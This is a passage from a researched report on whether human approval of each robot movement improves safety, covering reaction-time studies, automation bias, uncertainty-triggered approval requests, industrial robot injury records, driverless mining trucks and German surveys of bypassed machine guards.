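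## Whether human approvers catch dangerous movements

Paying for approvers makes sense only if they refuse movements that would hurt someone or ruin the work. In the experiments most similar to this job, people often missed such movements or accepted bad proposals from a machine. They probably do better when they review only a few doubtful proposals and have enough time to examine each one.

### Too late with a stop button

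A person watching a robot with a stop button has to notice the movement, judge it dangerous and press the button before the arm arrives. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, wrote the total time as

T = Tp + Td + Tm

where Tp is the time for perception, Td for the decision and Tm for moving the hand. The watcher is too late if T exceeds the distance to the victim divided by the arm's speed. An arm moving at 2 m per second covers 2 m while a person takes one second to react, and then it still has to brake.

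Alert people can react to a wrong movement in less than one second. Helander and colleagues had nine men watch a robot arm move back and forth and press a button whenever it overshot its target, which happened three times in every 20 to 30 movements. The men took about 0.4 seconds when the arm moved at 15 cm per second and 0.25 seconds at 45 cm per second, since a faster overshoot is easier to see. But they had practised and knew which fault to expect. In an earlier Japanese experiment, people pressed a button to raise a robot arm and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to stop it, and a response two standard deviations slower than average would take 1.42 seconds.

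| Reaction time | Travel at 0.25 m/s | Travel at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 s (alert men, arm at 0.25 m/s) | 8 cm | 0.6 m |
| 0.53 s (average in the Japanese test) | 13 cm | 1.1 m |
| 1.42 s (slow response in the Japanese test) | 36 cm | 2.8 m |

Nobody in these experiments faced an arm moving at 2 m per second, so the last column assumes that reaction times stay the same.

A better emergency stop button helps only a little. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, Collins (1989) timed how long 12 men took to reach the button after they had noticed a fault and let go of a touch pad. They took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds, depending on the button's size and position. A fast robot arm would travel 22 to 34 cm in that time alone.

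Working conditions make a bigger difference. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, found that an arm travelled further before people stopped it if they were also doing a demanding task, the light was very dim or the movement began at the edge of their vision. Beauchamp recommended a limit of 17 cm per second near robots without a dead-man switch, an early name for an enabling device. The limit in manual mode is still 25 cm per second, but the enabling device is now compulsory.

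*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested language models as the software that interprets a person's commands to a humanoid. It reports typical delays of 1.3 to 5.9 seconds per command, depending on the model, compared with milliseconds for a certified protective stop. A supervisor who has to stop such a robot by voice rather than with a button could therefore lose several seconds after reacting.

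### Judging a movement before it happens

Approval in advance avoids this race, but the approver has to predict a movement instead of watching it.

Experiments in which people accept or reject a robot's proposed movements seem to be scarce. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar experiment, in which 32 novices judged whether 14 movements of a Baxter robot's arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person did this in three ways: watching the real arm with a stop button in hand, studying a preview on a monitor, and looking through a headset that superimposed the planned movement on the real table. In the two preview conditions the arm never moved, so people's judgments had no consequences.

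| Method | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (d′) | Average time per movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching with a stop button | 60% | 0.82 | Not comparable |
| Preview on a monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19.4 s |
| Preview in a headset | 76% | 1.79 | 12.0 s |

Random guessing would give 50%. The headset was clearly better than the other two methods, but the small difference between the monitor and the stop button could be due to chance. Everyone used the stop button first, so practice may explain some of the headset's advantage over it.

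Sensitivity, or d′, measures how well someone can tell dangerous movements from safe ones, regardless of how readily they approve movements. It comes from signal detection theory, in which an approver refuses any movement that seems more dangerous than some threshold. A more cautious approver sets a lower threshold and so refuses more movements of both kinds. Under the theory's standard assumptions, an approver with the headset users' average sensitivity would have to refuse 44% of safe movements to catch 95% of collisions. With the monitor, the figure is 76%, and factories would be unlikely to tolerate either rate for long.

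The task was deliberately hard, with blocks hidden behind other blocks, and an experienced worker in a familiar cell would probably do better. But if each of six approvals in a 30-second cycle took 12 seconds instead of two, the cycle would grow to 102 seconds and the robot would lose 71% of its output.

Better previews of a robot's movements might help approvers, but they have drawbacks. In a six-person pilot for *ReachVox* (2025), semi-transparent copies of the arm along its path helped people judge how much space it would sweep through but also hid important parts of the scene. In *XR-DT* (2025), showing people a robot's planned path raised their average trust rating from 2.20 to 4.75, while their safety rating rose only from 2.87 to 3.54. People who trust a robot more may be quicker to approve its movements without being better at spotting dangerous ones.

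People can miss dangerous movements even when they watch a video afterwards. In *SafeStage* (2026), reviewers labelled 240 videos of simulated robots as safe or unsafe, using a written safety requirement for each. Automatic checks flagged almost 99% of the cases that the reviewers labelled unsafe. But *SafeStage* warns that brief contacts and slightly inadequate clearances can be hard to see in such videos. A remote approver watching a camera feed would have the same trouble, and would have to judge the movement before it happened.

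### Thousands of safe movements

Participants in Rosen and colleagues' study judged 14 movements with each method. But a person who took two seconds to approve each of six movements per cycle would approve about 4,100 in an eight-hour shift, and nearly all of them would be safe.

People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, often within the first half-hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A related problem, complacency, arises when people have other work to do and stop checking a machine that usually performs well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. An approver who serves three robots, or loads parts between approvals, is working under the conditions that produce complacency.

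Approvers also have reason to refuse less often when dangerous movements are rare. Suppose one movement in 10,000 is dangerous. An approver with the headset users' sensitivity and no bias towards approving or refusing would catch it about four times in five, but would also refuse about 1,850 safe movements. Because almost every refusal would be a mistake, the approver would soon learn to approve more. Helander and colleagues expected pressure to "keep the line moving" to have the same effect, since people demand stronger evidence of danger when stopping the robot has a downside.

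Loss of skill makes rare interventions even harder. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with the cases it cannot handle, while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. As the machine improves, its supervisor gets even less practice. An excavator operator who digs every day knows how wet clay behaves, but after two years of approving an excavator's plans, the same person may be slower to recognise a bad scoop and clumsier at taking over.

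Experience does not always make people intervene sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnels. They all saw the same recorded run, in which the robot got stuck, and each could intervene once by giving it a new point to drive to. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five with a lot. The more experienced people knew that the robot sometimes freed itself, so they gave it more time.

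That patience avoids needless interventions when the worst outcome is a stuck robot, but it could be dangerous near an arm that is drifting towards a colleague. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) includes a similar delay in its model of a supervisor, who steps in only after the robot's recent errors add up to more than a set tolerance. The paper assumes this delay rather than measuring it, but a tolerant supervisor could plausibly be late in this way.

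### Accepting the machine's proposal

An approver who is paying full attention may still defer to the robot. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal too readily, even when other information contradicts it. It leads people to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. Two approvers who each missed one danger in four would together miss one in 16 if they judged independently, but if both defer to the robot, the second will catch far fewer of the dangers the first misses.

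How often people follow wrong advice from automation varies widely. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), people chose between two manoeuvres with the help of an automated aid. They followed its advice in 75.3% of trials when it was right and 56.6% when it was wrong, so they noticed only some of its errors.

Experts can be misled as well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell further, from 79.7% to 19.8%.

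*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found much less automation bias. Members of the general public followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0%, and cadets at West Point, the US military academy, did so at a rate of 3.9%. These experiments used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be averaged into an error rate for robot approvers. They suggest that the rate depends heavily on the task and the people.

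Effort is one reason for the variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and people with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Approval screens often make refusing harder than approving, which takes one click. An approver who refuses may have to explain why, wait for a new plan and answer for the lost output.

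The evidence on how time pressure affects automation bias is mixed. The effect may depend on the task, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology. Giving approvers more time therefore may not prevent bias, though Rosen and colleagues' results suggest that people need at least several seconds to understand an unfamiliar movement.

The way a system presents its proposal may matter too. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared ways of supporting airline pilots' decisions. Pilots who received only ready-made recommendations relied on them too much and thought less about problems beyond the system's limits. They were also no faster than pilots who received continuous support while working towards their own decision. A robot that presents a finished movement for approval resembles the recommendation-only system.

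Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, found that explanations made people better at judging whether AI-generated plans were correct. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, however, making an aid more transparent did not significantly change how often people followed its bad advice. On average, they followed it 60.6% of the time with the more transparent aid and 51.3% with the less transparent one, a difference that chance could explain.

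Approving a task also doesn't prevent a robot from carrying out a good plan badly. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), software assistants based on language models planned everyday tasks and then tried to carry them out. Of the 717 tasks with the highest-quality plans, 235 still ended with the wrong result, usually because the assistant filled in a detail incorrectly or attempted an invalid action. Newer models would presumably fail less often, but someone who approves "lift the pipe and lay it in the trench" still has not checked where the excavator will grip the pipe.

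### Robots that ask only when unsure

A firm can reduce the number of approvals by having the robot decide which movements need one. The robot calculates how uncertain it is about each movement and asks for help only above a threshold. ThriftyDAgger, a method described in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, uses two such scores:

- Novelty is the amount of disagreement among several copies of the controller, which developers have trained separately. If the copies propose very different movements, the situation is probably unlike the training data.
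- Risk is a learned estimate of the probability that the task will fail.

The developers first decide what share of movements a person can review. If it is 5%, they set the thresholds so that only about the highest-scoring 5% trigger a request. Once a person has taken over, the robot gets control back when its proposed action matches the person's and the estimated risk has fallen below a second threshold.

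A lower threshold for requesting approval catches more errors but produces more requests. The invented example below assumes that a robot proposes 1,000 movements, 20 of them bad, and that approvers become less careful as the number of requests grows.

| Share of movements sent to a person | Requests | Bad movements among them | Share of those the approver refuses | Bad movements stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
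| 2% | 20 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 5% | 50 | 15 | 90% | 13.5 |
| 20% | 200 | 19 | 75% | 14.3 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 20 | 60% | 12 |

In this example, requiring approval for every movement stops fewer bad movements than requiring it for one in 20. Raising the share from 5% to 20% stops less than one additional bad movement and quadruples the work. The result depends on how quickly approvers become less careful as their workload grows, which no experiment described here has measured for robots. If they refused 90% of bad movements at any workload, requiring approval for every movement would stop the most. Selective requests also give approvers more frequent practice with real problems, which appear in 15 of 50 requests instead of 20 of 1,000.

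Developers can also set the threshold to limit the number of missed errors. Suppose they collect 99 movements that went wrong in testing and rank them by the robot's uncertainty. If they place the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, on average 5% of future bad movements will fall below it and go ahead without a request for approval. Statisticians call this conformal prediction. KnowNo, a 2023 method for robots that plan with language models, used it to decide which next steps were plausible, and the robot asked a person if more than one remained.

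The 5% figure holds only while future errors resemble those in the test. If a builder moves an excavator from sand to clay, the scores may no longer mean the same thing. A robot can also assign high confidence to a wrong movement, and then nobody reviews it. The fault detector on the soldering line in Pohang caught 78% of failures in later tests, so a system that relied on it alone to request help would have missed more than a fifth of them.

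ThriftyDAgger's risk score has another gap, because it estimates whether the task will fail, not whether somebody will get hurt. A robot may be very likely to finish a job and still swing a beam over a worker's head. *Physical AI* therefore treats human takeover as an addition to physical safety mechanisms. It also calls for a time limit on the handover. If a robot asks for help while it is moving, the person again has to react faster than the arm moves, so the robot should reach a safe state before it asks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that people also need to be able to step in unprompted, which covers some of the cases the robot fails to flag.

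### Making approval effective

Samsami argues that a firm should quantify its review capacity and compare it with the volume of output to review. A person who needs 12 seconds per movement and spends half of each hour on approvals can review 150 movements an hour. A robot that makes six movements in each 30-second cycle makes 720 an hour, almost five times as many. Approving each stage of the truck trips at Naruse Dam would require only 47 approvals an hour.

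The approver also has to be able to see what could go wrong. People can check whether a crane's path crosses a walkway or a trench plan runs through a marked gas main, but they cannot tell from a preview whether a gripper will slip or an arm will press too hard. Supervision ranks low among protective measures, which is a reason to leave forces, speeds and distances to automatic limits and to ask the approver about the job as a whole.

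Making approvers stop and think can help them catch dangerous movements. Samsami cites research in which this reduced people's reliance on a machine's advice. For example, an approver might have to mark where the load will end up before the system shows the robot's plan. This takes time, so it suits a few important steps better than thousands of routine ones.

Approvers must also be able to refuse a movement easily and without penalty. Samsami notes that requirements for human review often fail because reviewers lack the information, time or standing to challenge the system.

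A firm can test whether approvers catch dangerous movements by occasionally proposing one that it knows to be dangerous, and blocking the movement if the approver accepts it. If an approver catches 29 of these in a row, the firm can be 95% confident that the approver catches at least 90% of faults of that kind. The planted faults would also give approvers some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation takes away.

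## How safe robots are when nobody approves their movements

Factory robots have run for decades without anyone approving each movement, so injury records give some idea of the danger. In the United States, robots kill roughly one to three workers a year, most of them while clearing a jam, repairing the robot or doing similar work. Injuries in other countries follow a similar pattern. Learned controllers have far too short a record to support a comparable estimate.

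### Deaths

In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) searched the federal census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths in 26 years, 34 involving stationary robots and seven involving mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power.

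Other counts differ. EHS Today reports that researchers at NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research, had previously found at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) found 27 in OSHA's incident reports from 1984 to 2013. The counts may differ partly because there is no agreed definition of a robot. Layne, also at NIOSH, thinks the figure of 41 may be too low because the search depended on the wording of short descriptions.

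The three counts imply between 0.9 and 2.5 deaths a year. For comparison, 5,070 American workers died from injuries at work in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Robots cause a tiny share of these deaths, but few people work near robots, and none of the counts includes the hours they spend there.

Deaths per robot have probably fallen. Layne found seven to nine deaths in the United States in each period of five or six years, while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. However, the number of robots in the United States may have grown more slowly than the world total.

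### What the workers were doing

Layne's study did not record whether the robots were in automatic mode. It did record maintenance, which 24 of the 41 descriptions mention. The true number may be higher, because many early descriptions were very brief. The descriptions from 2005 to 2017 are fuller, and 16 of those 22 mention maintenance. Where a description gives the type of maintenance, most of the workers were freeing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

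Some of the other 17 deaths may have happened during maintenance that the descriptions left out. A robot can be in automatic mode during maintenance, and it may be standing still, waiting for a signal, when somebody reaches in.

Several of the cases Layne recounts fit this pattern. In one that NIOSH investigated in 1984, a worker entered a die-casting cell without shutting off the power, and the arm struck the worker. Another worker was pulling debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again. The first American robot death, in 1979, differed in that the arm, which retrieved parts at a car plant, kept working after it hit the worker, and nobody found the victim for 30 minutes.

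Nonfatal injuries happen in similar circumstances. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Of these, 43% happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but during abnormal jobs such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, checking products or responding to an emergency. In Japan, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) found that accidents most often happened after someone entered the robot's working area for maintenance and inspection. OSHA cites earlier Swedish and Japanese studies that also found many accidents outside normal operation. The pattern is more convincing than any single count because these studies used different records in different countries.

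Most robot-related injuries are minor. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 insurance claims. In 85% of them, the worker missed no more than seven days of work. Six workers were permanently unable to return to any job, and their claims made up about half of the total cost.

Many of the Ohio injuries had little to do with how the robot moved. Contact with objects or equipment was involved in 58%, while 21% came from overexertion, such as lifting robot parts, and 11% from falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 claims the robot had no power, so approving its movements could not have prevented those injuries.

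Manufacturing claims in Ohio fell from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology contributed, but they did not test this, and 2020 was the first year of the pandemic. They identified 336 claims with uncaged robots and 150 with caged ones. These counts cannot show whether fences help, because the researchers could not classify more than half of the claims and did not know how many robots of each kind were in use.

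*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) examined employers' reports to OSHA of the most serious non-fatal injuries from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 accidents, and the typical injuries were amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23, mostly with fractures of the legs and feet. The study recommends guards and sensors that can detect a single hand or foot. A person approving movements from across the room or through a camera would have trouble seeing a finger in the robot's path.

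### Which accidents approval could have prevented

OSHA's manual describes four typical accidents and their possible causes. The table considers whether movement-by-movement approval would have helped.

| Accident | Would approval have helped? | What else could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A robot moved unexpectedly during programming and hit a worker | Yes, if the worker could see and understand the next movement | An enabling device |
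| A worker entered a running cell, and the back of the arm pinned the worker against a post | Only if the approver noticed the worker | A guard that triggers a protective stop; a better position for the post |
| Someone switched on the power by accident, and the arm hit a maintenance worker's hand | Probably not, since the arm moved when the power came on | Lockout/tagout |
| A worker cleaned a sensor, which sent the robot a signal to resume | Only if the approver noticed the worker | Lockout/tagout; a manual restart |

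In the last case, a single approval before the restart would have protected the worker as well as approving every later movement would. Approving each movement adds protection mainly in the second case, when someone slips into a cell during production, because the approver has another chance to notice them every few seconds. An approver might not have prevented the 1979 death, but would probably have stopped the arm long before half an hour had passed.

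A working gate switch also protects someone who enters the robot's cell, without depending on anyone's attention. Lee and colleagues traced 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, such as going into dangerous places. This is weak support for having a second person watch, because someone who goes into a cell to free a jam is often the person who would be approving the robot's movements, and will already have decided that it is safe to go in.

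Layne concludes that the best protection against conventional robots is to keep people out of the guarded area and to cut and lock the power during non-routine work. Lockout already lets the worker block any movement, and it is most useful in the situations where most of the deaths occurred.

### Injury rates in factories with more robots

Counts of robot accidents leave out the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous jobs. Economists have tried to measure the overall effect by comparing injury rates in places with more and fewer robots.

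Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, used OSHA data from about 80,000 American workplaces a year between 2005 and 2011. The injury rate is

rate = injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

where 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A factory with 15 injuries in 500,000 hours therefore has a rate of 6 per 100 workers.

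Gihleb and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to robots reduced injuries by about 16%. If exposure followed a bell curve, an increase of that size would move an average workplace above 84% of the others in exposure. The reduction was 28% in manufacturing, and they found none in sectors that used few robots. In the published version (2022), they estimated the reduction at about 1.2 injuries per 100 workers, which would mean three fewer injuries a year in the example factory.

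The researchers found a similar benefit in Germany, where the same increase in exposure to robots went with a 25% lower risk of accidents at work. But they detected no significant effect on the most severe injuries in the United States. American counties with more exposure also had more deaths from drugs and alcohol, which the researchers suggest may reflect pressure on jobs. German workers showed no significant change in mental health.

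De Simone, Guarascio and Reljic, in *The impact of robots on workplace injuries and deaths*, studied manufacturing in the European Union from 2011 to 2019. Their statistical method was designed to separate the effect of robots on safety from other reasons safer industries might buy more of them. A 10% increase in robots reduced injuries by 1.96% and deaths by 0.066%. The effect on deaths is too small to show up in most countries' annual figures. The benefits appeared only in high-tech sectors and in some countries.

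These studies compare workplaces that have more robots with workplaces that have fewer, so they cannot isolate the effect of approval. But hardly any of these robots can have needed a person to approve each movement in production. Robots in manufacturing prevented more injuries than they caused, even including any injuries that resulted from the lack of approval. Most of the benefit presumably came from people no longer doing the heavy lifting, welding and press work themselves. A robot that waited for approval would also do those jobs, but more slowly.

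### How faster work injures people in warehouses

Robots can also injure people without touching them. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that warehouse robots were associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries and a 77% increase in non-severe ones. The study compared Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres with its traditional ones, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025). Severe injuries are those that make an employee miss work, such as a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive strain, which may lead to lighter duties but no missed days.

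Both changes follow from how people and machines divide the work. In a traditional warehouse, workers walk long distances and lift heavy loads. Machines do much of this in a robotic centre, so workers have fewer chances to fall or get crushed. But the workers who remain do a narrower range of tasks at a faster pace. Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of the rise in minor injuries to this pace. In online posts, some workers at robotic centres described targets two to three times as high as those elsewhere. The rise in minor injuries was especially sharp during busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

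If each pick carries the same small risk of a strain, doubling the number of picks doubles the expected number of strains. A 77% rise is therefore unsurprising where targets have doubled. Repetition could increase the risk further, because a worker who no longer walks between shelves keeps using the same muscles.

Whether total injuries rise depends on the mix at the start. Let s be the share of injuries that were severe before the robots arrived. The total changes by

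−0.40s + 0.77(1 − s)

which is zero when s is about 0.66. Total injuries therefore rise unless about two-thirds of them were severe to begin with. If half were severe, the total would rise by 18.5%, even though fewer people would miss work.

OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* cites a union coalition's report that Amazon's robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, over 54% more than its other sites. This seems to contradict the study, but both findings could be correct if the coalition counts injuries that led to lighter duties as serious. The coalition's comparison is also unadjusted, and the robotic sites may differ from the others in size, age or the goods they handle.

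Manufacturing, by contrast, had fewer injuries overall and no clear change in the most severe ones. A likely reason is that a fenced welding robot replaces the welder, whereas a warehouse robot brings shelves to a person who must keep up with it.

Making robots faster can cause this harm, which a safety scanner can't detect. Requiring approval for each movement would slow the robots and might prevent some wrist injuries, but a lower target would do the same more efficiently. Burtch's co-author Brad Greenwood and colleagues recommend realistic performance goals, careful job design and rotating people between tasks, according to George Mason University. If competition pushes firms to speed up their robots, the workers who load and unload them may be hurt by the pace of work well before a robot hits anyone.

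### Driverless mining trucks

Surface mines have used driverless haul trucks for more than ten years, which makes these trucks one of the best available precedents for large machines on building sites. A central system assigns each truck a path, and control room operators oversee the fleet without approving individual turns.

At BHP's Jimblebar iron-ore mine in Western Australia, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years in which the company introduced driverless trucks, according to the University of Queensland's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024). AMSJ, an Australian mine safety journal, reported that BHP executive Brandon Craig told investors Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than the company's mines without driverless trucks.

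One figure compares the mine with its own past and the other with other mines, so they need not match. Both are based on incidents that BHP recorded, and an incident may involve no injury. The mine may also have improved its roads, training or traffic rules during those four years. Even so, the reductions are large enough that the driverless trucks are probably safer than the ones people drove.

There is less evidence on output. The University of Queensland mentions significant cost savings and productivity benefits, and Craig expected "significant" gains in production, but neither gives a figure. BHP apparently believed in the savings, since it planned to have driverless trucks carry about 85% of its ore in Western Australia within four years.

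Three incidents show what can still go wrong:

- A control-room operator told a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round so that an excavator could load it. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way did not know the truck's path, and the two collided, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*.
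- When a communications trailer failed, two driverless trucks stopped, as they should. Two operators went out to recover them by hand, and the trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the operators tried to climb aboard. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* classes this as a near miss.
- Two of Fortescue's driverless trucks collided at slow speed in February 2019. Fully Loaded, a transport news site, quotes the state regulator's response, which stressed that operators must be competent and that it is critical to verify local conditions.

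The water-cart collision complicates the case for human approval, because a person had ordered the manoeuvre that led to it. The operator could see the intersection on a screen and had little reason to suspect that drivers in the pit could not see it. A second approval would probably not have helped unless the approver knew what was missing on the ground.

In the near miss, as in the factory deaths, a machine had stopped, people approached to get it working again, and it moved. In both settings, the danger often comes during recovery from a stop, and the most important approval is the one that lets the machine restart.

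Mines are easier to control than most building sites. Mine operators can restrict entry, train everyone who drives there and keep pedestrians away from haul roads. The Jimblebar figures are therefore weak evidence of how safe an excavator would be beside a pipe-laying crew. They are more relevant to a dam or a large earthworks site where the contractor can keep people out.

### How little a clean trial proves

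Nobody appears to have published an injury rate for robots with learned controllers or for humanoids. Layne's data end in 2017 and the Ohio data in 2020, and Layne thought most of the deaths involved traditional industrial robots. When Layne wrote, the national coding system had no separate code for robots, let alone for those with learned controllers. News reports of individual humanoid accidents can't be used to calculate a rate without a count of the hours the machines worked.

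The trials that companies have published are too short to show much about how safe the robots are. If a robot injures people at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without an injury is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n hours without an injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The table gives this upper limit for two trials described earlier, assuming that nobody was hurt in either.

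| Running time without an injury | Highest injury rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5.2 hours, as in the soldering run in Pohang | One per 1.7 hours |
| 1,250 hours, as with Figure 02 at BMW | One per 417 hours |
| 876,000 hours, or 100 robots running non-stop for a year | One per 292,000 hours |
| 3 million hours | One per million hours |

The rate in the last row equals the failure limit for performance level d, the usual grade for a robot's safety functions. A single robot would have to run continuously for 342 years to demonstrate that rate in this way.

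Deaths are rarer, so testing for them takes even longer. The American rate of workplace deaths across all jobs in 2024 was 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers, or about one per 61 million hours of work. Showing that a robot kills no more often than that would take about 182 million hours without a death. The 25,000 Atlas humanoids that Hyundai's parent group plans to use would take ten months to work that many hours, even if they never stopped. By then, any serious flaw they shared would already be in thousands of machines.

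These calculations show that a firm cannot establish the robots' safety just by running them for a few weeks without an accident, though they do not show that the robots are dangerous. Engineers can, however, test a protective stop directly by triggering it thousands of times and measuring how far the arm travels. This is a strong reason to make people's safety depend on the stop rather than on the learned controller.

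### Why task failures matter for safety

Published trials show how often learned controllers fail at their tasks, and those failures also affect safety. A loose cable or a dropped crate may hurt nobody by itself, but someone usually has to deal with it, and much of the harm from conventional robots has occurred when people stepped in to fix such problems.

At the failure rate in Siemens' crate-moving trial, a worker might have to go to the humanoid as often as six times an hour. In Pohang, people stepped in about once an hour. MTU's conventional grinding system can run all weekend without anyone going near it. If each visit carried the same risk, a less reliable robot would be more dangerous because workers would approach it more often, even if its movements were no more hazardous.

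Each visit may well be less risky with newer robots, since many of them slow down when people approach. Remote human help, like the service Plus One Robotics sells, also improves safety by reducing the number of visits and so keeping people away from the machine. It doesn't require anyone to approve routine movements.

A robot's safety also depends on what it is holding. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* describes experiments in which the German Aerospace Center fitted a KUKA lightweight arm, a type of robot meant to work near people, with sharp tools such as a screwdriver, a knife or a needle. The researchers ran the arm into soft material such as lamb tissue and artificial skin, with and without a function that detects a collision and stops the arm. Without that function, the tools penetrated deep into the tissue.

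An integrator who installs a taught robot knows which tool it will hold and can set safety limits for that tool. A robot with a learned controller may pick up a sponge and then a knife while tidying a workbench. Limits that suit the sponge could be useless with the knife, so the firm has to restrict what the robot may pick up or set the limits for the most dangerous object within reach.

### How far the older record applies

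The safety record of conventional robots applies best to fenced robots that run a learned controller. The arm's movements may be new, but the fence, the gate switch and the lockout procedure work the same way whatever software moves the arm. Robots can still throw parts or start fires, and workers still have to enter the fenced area to clear jams, perhaps more often at first. A firm that controls those entries well could reasonably expect an injury record similar to that of a taught robot.

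It applies much less well when people and the robot share a space. Deaths have been low partly because conventional robots spent most of their working hours with nobody in reach. Without a fence, a person may be within reach for the whole shift. If people used to spend ten minutes of each eight-hour shift near the arm and now spend all eight hours there, their exposure has risen 48-fold, and the risk per hour of exposure would have to fall by 98% to keep injuries at the same level.

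Force limits and separation monitoring might keep people safe when nobody approves a robot's movements, because people near a conventional arm in a jammed cell often had no such protection. But the accident data include too little about these measures to confirm this. Suresh and colleagues classed three-quarters of the Ohio claims as involving collaboration with a robot, but their category included ordinary welding and material handling, so it can't be used to judge how force-limited arms perform.

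The older record is least useful for judging humanoids. Of the 41 deaths that Layne found, 34 involved stationary robots, which cannot walk into someone or fall over. The mobile ones included laser-guided forklifts, which can stop without losing their balance. A two-legged machine that carries loads among people has the reach of an arm and the mobility of a vehicle, but unlike either, it can fall if it loses its balance.

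## Whether competition removes safeguards in practice

With so little evidence about learned controllers and humanoids, a cautious firm might keep human approval until it knows more, but competition would make that difficult if firms face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Nobody appears to have studied firms that dropped human approval of robots because of competition, so the best evidence comes from how firms and governments treat other safeguards. Workers in German factories bypass machine guards on a large scale, often to save time. In 2026, after industry warned about competitiveness, the European Union exempted machinery from direct application of the strictest part of its AI law, but ordered the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law.

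### Bypassed guards in German factories

A worker can bypass a guard by plugging a spare key into the switch of an open gate, so that the machine behaves as if the gate were shut. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), the first large study of the practice in Germany, asked 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, how common it was in metalworking firms. On average, they estimated that workers had disabled 37% of protective devices. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) divides this into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Safety specialists employed by the firms gave a lower estimate of almost a third.

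The German accident insurers ran a second survey between 2020 and 2022, with 839 respondents from many industries. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*. On 10% of machines, the safeguard was permanently disabled. Permanent disabling is especially dangerous because it also affects people who don't know about it.

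It is hard to tell whether bypassing has become less common. More than half of respondents (57.3%) thought it had declined over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought it had increased. But the newer survey's estimate for wood and metal firms was 39.6% of machines, close to the 37% of devices in the older survey. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a machine with four guards counts as bypassed even if a worker has disabled only one. Even so, if competition were steadily making bypassing more common, more respondents would probably have noticed an increase.

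Both surveys collected estimates, not measurements, although inspectors also documented 202 cases of bypassing for the first. For the second, the insurers recruited respondents through social media and at safety trade fairs and seminars, so they may have attracted people who already worried about the problem. The true share could be considerably lower, but bypassing is clearly common.

Some safeguards attract more bypassing than others:

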